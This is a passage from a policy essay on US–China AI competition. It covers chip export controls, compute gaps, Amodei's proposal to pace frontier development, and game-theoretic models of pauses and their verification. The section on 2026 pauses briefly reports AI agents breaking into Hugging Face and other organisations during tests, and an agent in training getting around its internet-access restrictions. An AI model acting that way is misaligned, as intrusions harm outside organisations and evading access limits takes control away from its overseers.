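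The $5.6 million figure was credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates that training took 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, but it uses only 37 billion of them at a time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse after 30.84 million hours of training on better chips. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each piece of text, eleven times as many as V3 uses, and it took eleven times as many hours to train.

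Amodei thought even this was roughly normal. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and he judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in training effort. Together, the two factors meant that a Chinese model costing an eighth as much as Sonnet would have been on trend. If Sonnet had cost $40 million (an invented figure, since he gave no exact one), a model on trend would have cost $5 million.

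### Why a low cost was bad news

Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* reports that Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent and that AI companies lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Investors seem to have feared mainly that American companies would buy fewer chips if good models could be this cheap. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, but also said cheaper AI would be a good thing.

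The investors were wrong about the chips. Three days before the crash, Meta had said it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and in April it raised the range to $64 billion to $72 billion. Alphabet announced $75 billion about a week after the crash and raised it to $85 billion in July and to more than $90 billion in October. These companies had customers waiting for capacity, so DeepSeek may not have caused the increases, but its success clearly didn't lead them to spend less.

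Amodei's essay explains why greater efficiency doesn't usually reduce spending. Suppose a $10 million model can do 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60 per cent. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company could get the 40 per cent model for $5 million, but it will usually spend the full $10 million on a better one because a more capable model is worth so much more. Companies would have this motive even without a rival, so it belongs in Richardson's g.

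The alarm about China was also reasonable, up to a point. A smaller budget is reassuring when Avala can't see what Borne has built and has to guess from its spending, but once Avala has seen Borne's best system, learning that it cost little is a reason to worry more. Suppose Avala thought the system had taken all of Borne's 80 units and then learns that it took 20. Borne is four times as efficient as Avala believed, and it has 60 units left to spend on something better. So a low budget reassures only people who know how much capability each unit buys, because Borne could halve its spending, double its efficiency and be as strong a rival as before.

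In 1976, by contrast, the CIA learned that Soviet weapons cost more than anyone had thought, and people who wanted a larger American defence budget treated that as alarming too. Apparently, people can make the same argument whether a rival's costs turn out to be higher or lower than expected.

### What the controls restricted

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the bans on advanced chips were the problem.

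The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip controls for the US Commerce Department, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The stated purpose did not include giving American companies more time for safety tests. The table draws on Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

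| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington stops sales of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designs the H800 to stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | Washington bans the H800 too. |
| December 2024 | Washington adds high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more chipmaking equipment. |
| April–July 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then lets them resume. |
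| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump opens sales of the more powerful H200, with officials reviewing each application. |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China. |

The reopening could have led to large sales. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 H200-class chips to buyers with Chinese ties, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July an American official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

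By then Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was approving imports case by case and that companies had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing let them into the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia did sell Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped selling them.

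The November rule targets a different route, renting computing power in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported that, before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, so much of the rule's effect depends on how narrowly officials read that exemption.

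### How far behind China is

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, which they get by dividing a chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million for China. A ChinaTalk colleague instead estimated the compute needed for the work that Chinese AI systems do, and got 2.8 million. The two hadn't compared notes beforehand, but the second estimate involved a lot of guessing, so the agreement may be partly luck.

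Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's stock of chips at about 5 million, or a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which China would have 13 or 14 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, about five times China's share. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a similar ratio but adds that RAND thinks the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Zakaria's total for China includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western ones, so the gap in chips they own is probably wider than five to one.

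Amodei's efficiency figures let us roughly convert these ratios into time. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model once efficiency has improved fivefold. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, this takes log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.16 years, or 14 months. The table compares that rate with a slower one, 1.68-fold a year, which Amodei's former team published in 2020. When compute is measured in H100s, an H200 counts as one H100 because the two chips have the same top speed and differ in their memory.

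| China's compute | Efficiency improves 4-fold a year | Efficiency improves 1.68-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the American level | 14 months behind | 37 months behind |
| A tenth of the American level | 20 months behind | 53 months behind |
| Falls by half | lag grows by 6 months | lag grows by 16 months |
| Gains the 879,868 approved chips | lag shrinks by 2–3 months | lag shrinks by 6–7 months |
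| Gains all 3.4 million requested chips | lag shrinks by 7 months | lag shrinks by 19 months |

This arithmetic assumes that both countries use the same share of their compute to train their best model, and it leaves out any growth in China's stock of compute while China catches up. Still, it suggests that a large cut in a rival's resources delays the rival less when methods are improving quickly.

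The measured lag in models is shorter than the table implies. In January 2025, Amodei put it at 7 to 10 months, the time between the training of Sonnet and that of DeepSeek's V3. This understates the lag, since Sonnet was still ahead on many tests. Qian's evidence, which runs into 2026, also shows Chinese models trailing by months. The lag may be this short because Chinese companies can learn from American models and published methods, and because American companies divide their larger stock of chips among several competing labs and many more customers.

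The lag is much longer in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. People can therefore cite China's chips to argue that it is far behind, or its models to argue that it is about to catch up.

### Whether the lead bought time or care

American companies didn't slow down during the four years of controls. They built more data centres each year, and the test periods Brundage described got shorter over the same years, even though the American lead was supposed to leave room for testing. Perhaps the companies would have hurried even more with a stronger Chinese rival, but nobody can check this.

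The controls may even have sped up American development a little. Nvidia can't make enough chips for everybody, so a chip it isn't allowed to sell to Tencent can go to Meta. The January 2026 rule protected this advantage by requiring exporters to show that their Chinese sales would not reduce supply to American customers. It also limited the chips they could send to China to half the number they sold for use in the United States.

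Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help with a cyberattack, so a larger American lead would not remove this fear, and a faster American model might not either.

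The decision to reopen sales is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of China drives American policy. The government wanted to win the race, yet it approved enough chips to raise China's compute by about a third. In WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), Trump defended the sales by saying that China would make its own chips if the United States didn't sell it any. That could justify keeping China dependent on Nvidia, but a government that thought a few months' lead decisive would probably not have taken the risk. Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales for months.

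### How China responded

Beijing wanted its own chips before the controls, and the controls probably made it want them more. It had created national funds for its chip industry in 2014 and 2019, and in 2024 it added a third with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy chips they would otherwise have considered too slow. On the day after the November rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI and help Chinese chipmaking.

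The spending hasn't yet produced many chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's yearly output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. These forecasts support Qian's point that China's spare electricity would be of little use during a slowdown.

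Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

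Jin and colleagues present this as an association. The release of ChatGPT could also be a cause, since it came less than two months after the first controls and set off a rush to language models everywhere. The comparison with American developers partly accounts for this. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese developers had a separate reason to prefer open ones.

Amodei argues that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since the company had plenty of chips and every leading lab regularly finds ways to save compute. He is probably right about most of the innovations, but some seem suited to restricted hardware. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training so that the chips kept computing while data moved between machines.

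Wherever the methods came from, DeepSeek published them. Amodei expected American labs to apply any they hadn't already discovered to their own multi-billion-dollar models. If scarcity did push Chinese engineers to be more efficient, the chip controls also helped American companies go faster, since those companies could use the resulting methods.

### A rival that won't spend and a rival that can't buy

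Chip controls restrict a rival that still wants to compete. In the contest model, doubling such a rival's costs more than halved its effort but barely reduced its spending. If the rival instead lost interest and valued the prize at 50 rather than 100, its effort would fall by the same amount, but its spending would fall along with it.

| | Rival's effort | Rival's spending | Other side's best response |
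|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rival values the prize half as much | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Rival's costs double | 11 | 22 | 22 |

So rising Chinese spending since 2022 doesn't show that the controls failed.

The model covers a single contest, but over several years a rival that had lost interest would behave differently from one facing higher costs. The first has no reason to restore its effort, while the second has good reason to build its own chip factories, look for smugglers and save compute, and its effort will recover if any of this works. The second rival's reduced effort is also no reassurance about its aims. Gorbachev's cuts calmed Washington partly because he had chosen them, whereas nobody in Washington concluded from DeepSeek's shortage of chips that China had become less ambitious.

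Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s is harder to classify. Blocking chips that Chinese companies had ordered held China back in the short run, but the government did it to create customers for Chinese chipmakers, which is an investment in competing for longer. An American official would therefore be mistaken to take those 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as a sign of restraint.

### Whether the controls help anyone to be careful

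The best argument for the controls is that a country can take its time only if it is ahead, and it can't create a lead at the moment it needs one. If American companies want four months to test a model, they must be at least four months ahead. Amodei argued that China could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth, so good enforcement could keep it from getting the millions of chips it would need. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues against reopening sales because three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Even if American leaders have so far used their lead to go faster, later leaders might use it to slow down if they still have it.

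That argument is sound about what a lead makes possible, but Amodei's 2025 essay treated the lead as something the United States might turn into a lasting advantage and did not mention slowing down. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level rises with the lead and falls with enmity. If the controls doubled the American lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.6.

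The chip controls create enmity between the United States and China. The November rule came out three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met, and the first talks between their governments on AI safety were also due. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the consensus between the two countries. The talks still went ahead, so the damage was limited. But Beijing would join a slowdown only if it believed that Washington wanted safety rather than permanent superiority, and the stated purpose of the controls makes that harder to believe.

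The controls are also an unreliable basis for a slowdown. Washington keeps changing them and enforces them unevenly, so a lab planning a long series of tests can't know how much of its lead over China will be left by the end. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. It opened sales of the H200 and then, ten months later, tightened access to better chips abroad. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Korea Times reported that the Commerce Department's delay in replacing an earlier rule had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

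These objections would be much weaker if the United States said in advance how it would use the lead. It could promise, for example, that American companies would give every new frontier model four months of outside testing as long as Chinese models remained at least six months behind. No American administration has attached such a promise to the chip controls.

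## Offers and decisions to slow down in 2025 and 2026

Besides imposing chip controls on rivals, governments can offer to restrain themselves, and so can companies. On 13 February 2025 Trump told reporters that he wanted to meet Xi Jinping and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and say to them, "let's cut our military budget in half".

Putin called the proposal a good idea and suggested that Russia and the United States could each cut military spending by half, with China free to join later. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States should set an example, and it defended China's own military spending as limited and necessary. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that the United States was spending roughly twice as much on defence as China and Russia combined. That ratio would have stayed the same if all three had halved their budgets, but if the United States had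 halved its budget first, it would have been spending only about as much as the other two combined.

In the simple contest model, such an offer is attractive but hard to carry out. Two equal rivals competing for a prize worth 100 can expect to gain 25 each if they both make an effort of 25. If both halve their effort, each still wins half the time and can expect to gain 37.5. But if one keeps its word and the other raises its effort to 23, the one that cheats can expect to gain 42 and the other only 23.

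None of the three came close to halving its budget. China raised its official defence budget by about 7 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion on top of its regular budget in July 2025, and Trump then asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. Russia planned to spend slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, but its government was short of money.

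Nobody cut spending, so the offer can't show how a government reacts when a rival does. It does show that a president's public wish for lower spending on all sides is weak evidence of what his own government will do. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave The Washington Times one reason the offer might not last. Even if Trump was friendlier towards China and Russia, he would leave office in four years, and tensions could return.

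### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to pace AI development, or deliberately advance it more slowly than is technically possible. He argued that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. He therefore wanted democracies to keep the lead as large as possible through stronger chip controls and action against companies that train their models on the answers of American models.

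On this argument, a company uses up its lead when it slows down. If Avala is six months ahead of Borne and takes four months to test a new system, it has two months left and can't run the same tests on its next system without falling behind. But if a spending cut slowed Borne to three-quarters of Avala's normal speed, Avala's lead would otherwise grow by three months a year, so it could test for three months every year without shrinking its lead. So if Amodei is right, lower Chinese spending should give American companies more room to slow down, provided that it slows Chinese progress.

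David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanted to keep the whole US lead over China, whereas Amodei would use some of a similar lead for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted.

The government did not want to slow down either. Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, and Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). It also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent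 wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they made but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

Johnson's objection would be a good one against an open-ended halt, but Amodei proposed slowing down by less than the lead. The objection doesn't answer that proposal unless the lead is too small to give any of it up or something else about China worries Johnson. Amodei himself told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

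Chinese commentators suspected that the proposal was a trick. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving and wanted everyone else to slow down while they continued. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. China Daily dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

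These are commentators in state media, so their views may differ from what officials think privately. But Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion by calling for restraint and, at the same time, for tighter controls on China. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at Trivium, thinks that Beijing takes AI risks seriously and plans a good deal of regulation. She thinks it won't accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem. Sinocism's *Sharp China*, another podcast, also says that attempts to reach a pacing agreement will probably achieve little, and that Amodei's plan for forcing China to comply is misguided.

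### What competitors did when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down, but OpenAI had already done so briefly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how it then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The two-week pause covered models OpenAI was preparing for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

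Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, the pause covered OpenAI's latest models, and the company intended to resume only when confident that it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

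The table shows what OpenAI and other developers did in these weeks. It draws on company announcements and reports by 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, AFP, ETV Bharat, Reuters and 9to5Google.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | xAI | Released Grok 4.6 |
| 21 August | DeepSeek | Released an experimental version of V4 Flash |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.1 |
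| 3 September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 15 September | Meta | Mentioned that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first |

Most competitors, both American and Chinese, went ahead with their releases. Meta held a model back, but Zuckerberg cited Meta's own safety concerns and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The ModelTalk discussion described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

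That is weak evidence about how competitors respond to a slowdown. Developers train models for months before releasing them, so a release in August mostly reflects decisions made in the spring. If DeepSeek had reacted to OpenAI's pause by training more slowly, nobody outside the company would have seen the effect by October. Nathan Lambert, a regular on ModelTalk, doubts that anybody can measure the frontier at all.

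The pauses also gave competitors little to respond to. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, everyone could expect it to resume, and it began releasing its most capable model six days after restarting the big training run. In Gan's model of three competing labs, even a substantial slowdown by one company may barely affect the other two. All the companies had also heard about the same break-ins, so if several had become more cautious in September, they might have been reacting to the danger rather than to OpenAI.

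The pauses show that a developer can take more care even when its rivals are no weaker. OpenAI stopped some of its training because it had lost control of its own agents, and it did not wait for a Chinese company to do the same.

### What Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down

A longer American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers, because some of their progress builds on American work. In his warning, Amodei assumes that Chinese projects would continue at full speed. ChinaTalk examined that assumption by estimating how much China gains from drafting, which means following a leader closely to progress with fewer resources.

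The best-known way for a developer to benefit from a rival's work is distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. Developers that are a few months behind can also use methods the leaders have already proved, or buy training materials once they are cheaper. If one of two otherwise identical labs waits a few months and buys the same training tasks for a tenth of the price, it gets the same results and has money left over. Researchers also read each other's publications and gossip at parties, and spies may steal secrets or whole models.

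ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The 6-to-7-month figure rests mainly on measurements by Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models of similar ability. The real gap may be about two months wider, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

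The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. That ratio is far higher than Epoch AI's five to one, partly because it compares leading labs rather than whole countries. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute calculates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that, or 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the measured one.

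The match is encouraging, but the evidence on distillation is thin and comes mostly from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. Another explanation for the small gap is that Chinese engineers use their compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing because labs with more compute can run more experiments and American labs can adopt any efficient Chinese method once it is public.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but they can't easily hide the code it writes for a customer or the steps it takes on the customer's computer. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding skills most. In one campaign that American companies detected in 2026, Alibaba used 151 million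 exchanges with a model to target software engineering and other long tasks.

### Less compute or later releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways for American companies to slow down. In the first, the government would restrict inputs to their progress, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the second, companies would keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it.

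A limit on compute would shorten the lead, but by less than the size of the limit suggests, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a quarter of those 13 months, or a little over three months. The table shows the results under two assumptions about drafting.

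| American compute compared with Chinese | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

American labs could therefore give up half their compute and probably stay ahead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. This is a rough calculation for a single cut. If American compute stayed fixed while China's kept growing, the lead would continue to shrink.

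Later releases would affect China differently. If American companies kept every new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, which is about as much time as drafting saves them. Their models would then be about 13 months behind the ones inside American labs, but still about 7 months behind the ones Americans had released. An American company would lose sales in the meantime, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese competitors.

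Longer tests before release would therefore use up little or none of the lead, so they are easier to defend against Johnson's objection than a slowdown in research would be. The argument is weaker if Chinese companies can steal unreleased models or learn about new methods from people who work on them. It is also weaker if the new barriers to distillation work, because Chinese companies then couldn't distill the models even after release.

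Delaying releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI. Unreleased models can also help their makers build the next ones, so a company could release models more cautiously without slowing development. People worried about dangers inside the labs would still want a limit on compute or research.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion about a leader that stops completely. In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds to its capability at a pace that doesn't depend on the leader, while learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the gap each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less and less to learn.

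For example, suppose the leader halts when it is 100 points ahead. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.2 from the leader. The leader's raw lead is six months, the time the follower would need to close the gap at that speed. The follower actually takes 12 months to catch up because its monthly gains shrink. After six months it is still 31 points behind and gains only 7.5 points a month.

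With a research speed of a, an initial gap of G, and a share δ of the gap closed each month, the time to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

This time is longer than the raw lead if the follower learns anything from the leader, and equal to it otherwise.

That much follows from the model's structure, but the 12-month catch-up time is an input. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, and calculated from them that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. A raw lead of eight months with the same catch-up time would imply only 58 per cent. The model also describes a future period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it is not a forecast for China today.

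The table shows how long the halted leader stays ahead if something about the follower changes. In Gan's full model, unlike in the example above, research can speed up over time.

| Follower | Months before it catches up |
|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 14.9 |
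| It learns nothing from the leader but starts out just as fast | 6.0 |
| It learns nothing from the leader and has equal compute | 4.4 |

A cut in the follower's spending would probably work like slower research, and it would give the leader little extra time. In the model, a lab needs four times as much compute to work twice as fast. The follower would have to lose about 44 per cent of its compute to slow its research by a quarter, and the leader would gain only a month and a half. The leader would gain about twice as much time if the follower learned from it half as fast.

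The leader also doesn't have to stop completely. Gan finds that it can stay ahead indefinitely by using just under 1 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, as long as both sides' compute grows equally fast. But its lead would still shrink, leaving it less time to react if something went wrong.

In Gan's scenario, how much a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the danger depends on what happens after one country reaches the final stage. If that country can then end the danger from the other, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If the follower carries on to the end at its own risk, the pause cuts it only from 99 to 94 per cent. The percentages are illustrative, but the contrast is a serious objection to relying on one country's restraint, because a leader that is careful for a year can still suffer from the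 other country's accident.

### What an agreement would have to verify

If both countries paused, neither would have to use up a lead, but each would worry that the other was secretly continuing. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent.

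Inspectors have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap stays the same. Quicker detection costs more, and at the price Gan assumes, the two countries will pay for it only until month 19 of the pause. At half that price they could keep the agreement going until about month 32, and at double the price they would never start. Gan chose the price and the countries' payoffs as illustrations, so the results indicate which conditions matter, not how long a treaty would last.

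Gan's results suggest that a weaker rival can make such an agreement either easier or harder to sustain. It can be easier because the rival would need longer to profit from cheating. With equal compute and a six-month lag, a follower that learns nothing from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the assumed price. But a weaker rival may also gain less from the agreement. If the leader expects 60 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts less than three months.

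Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires international verification. Verification is more feasible now than it may be later, because relatively few large data centres hold most AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all the best AI chips. But inspectors would face practical problems that a price for monitoring doesn't capture, since governments may refuse to let them into military data centres or hoard chips before an agreement begins.

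Better training methods would make it easier to train AI in secret. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 11,000 after two years at the lower rate and fewer than 30 at the higher one. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips in a data centre, but 30 would fit in an ordinary building. Barnett therefore expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to also need limits on research, which are harder to check.

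### What the companies and governments agreed

No agreement reached in 2026 came close to this. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. It could still make the companies more careful if the auditors are independent and the companies act on their findings. Since it applies to all six companies, none of them loses much to the others by signing.

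In September, the American and Chinese governments also held a dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington at the end of the month, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange on "super intelligence" by November, while it quotes the Chinese government as promising one on AI in November.

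Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Better tests could make development more careful in both countries without either having to slow down. According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

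Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported.

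That is a useful principle if both armed forces follow it, but the result is limited. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting included it. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding mainly extends that agreement. It also doesn't restrict how fast either country trains new models. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said people had to watch it carefully.

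It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or carried out the planned exchange on testing. The incident channel might help after an accident, but only if the country responsible used it. The Trivium podcast suggests that a major security incident could persuade Beijing to stop Chinese companies from giving away their best models. But it predicts, based on how China handled COVID-19, that Beijing would close itself off before sharing what happened.
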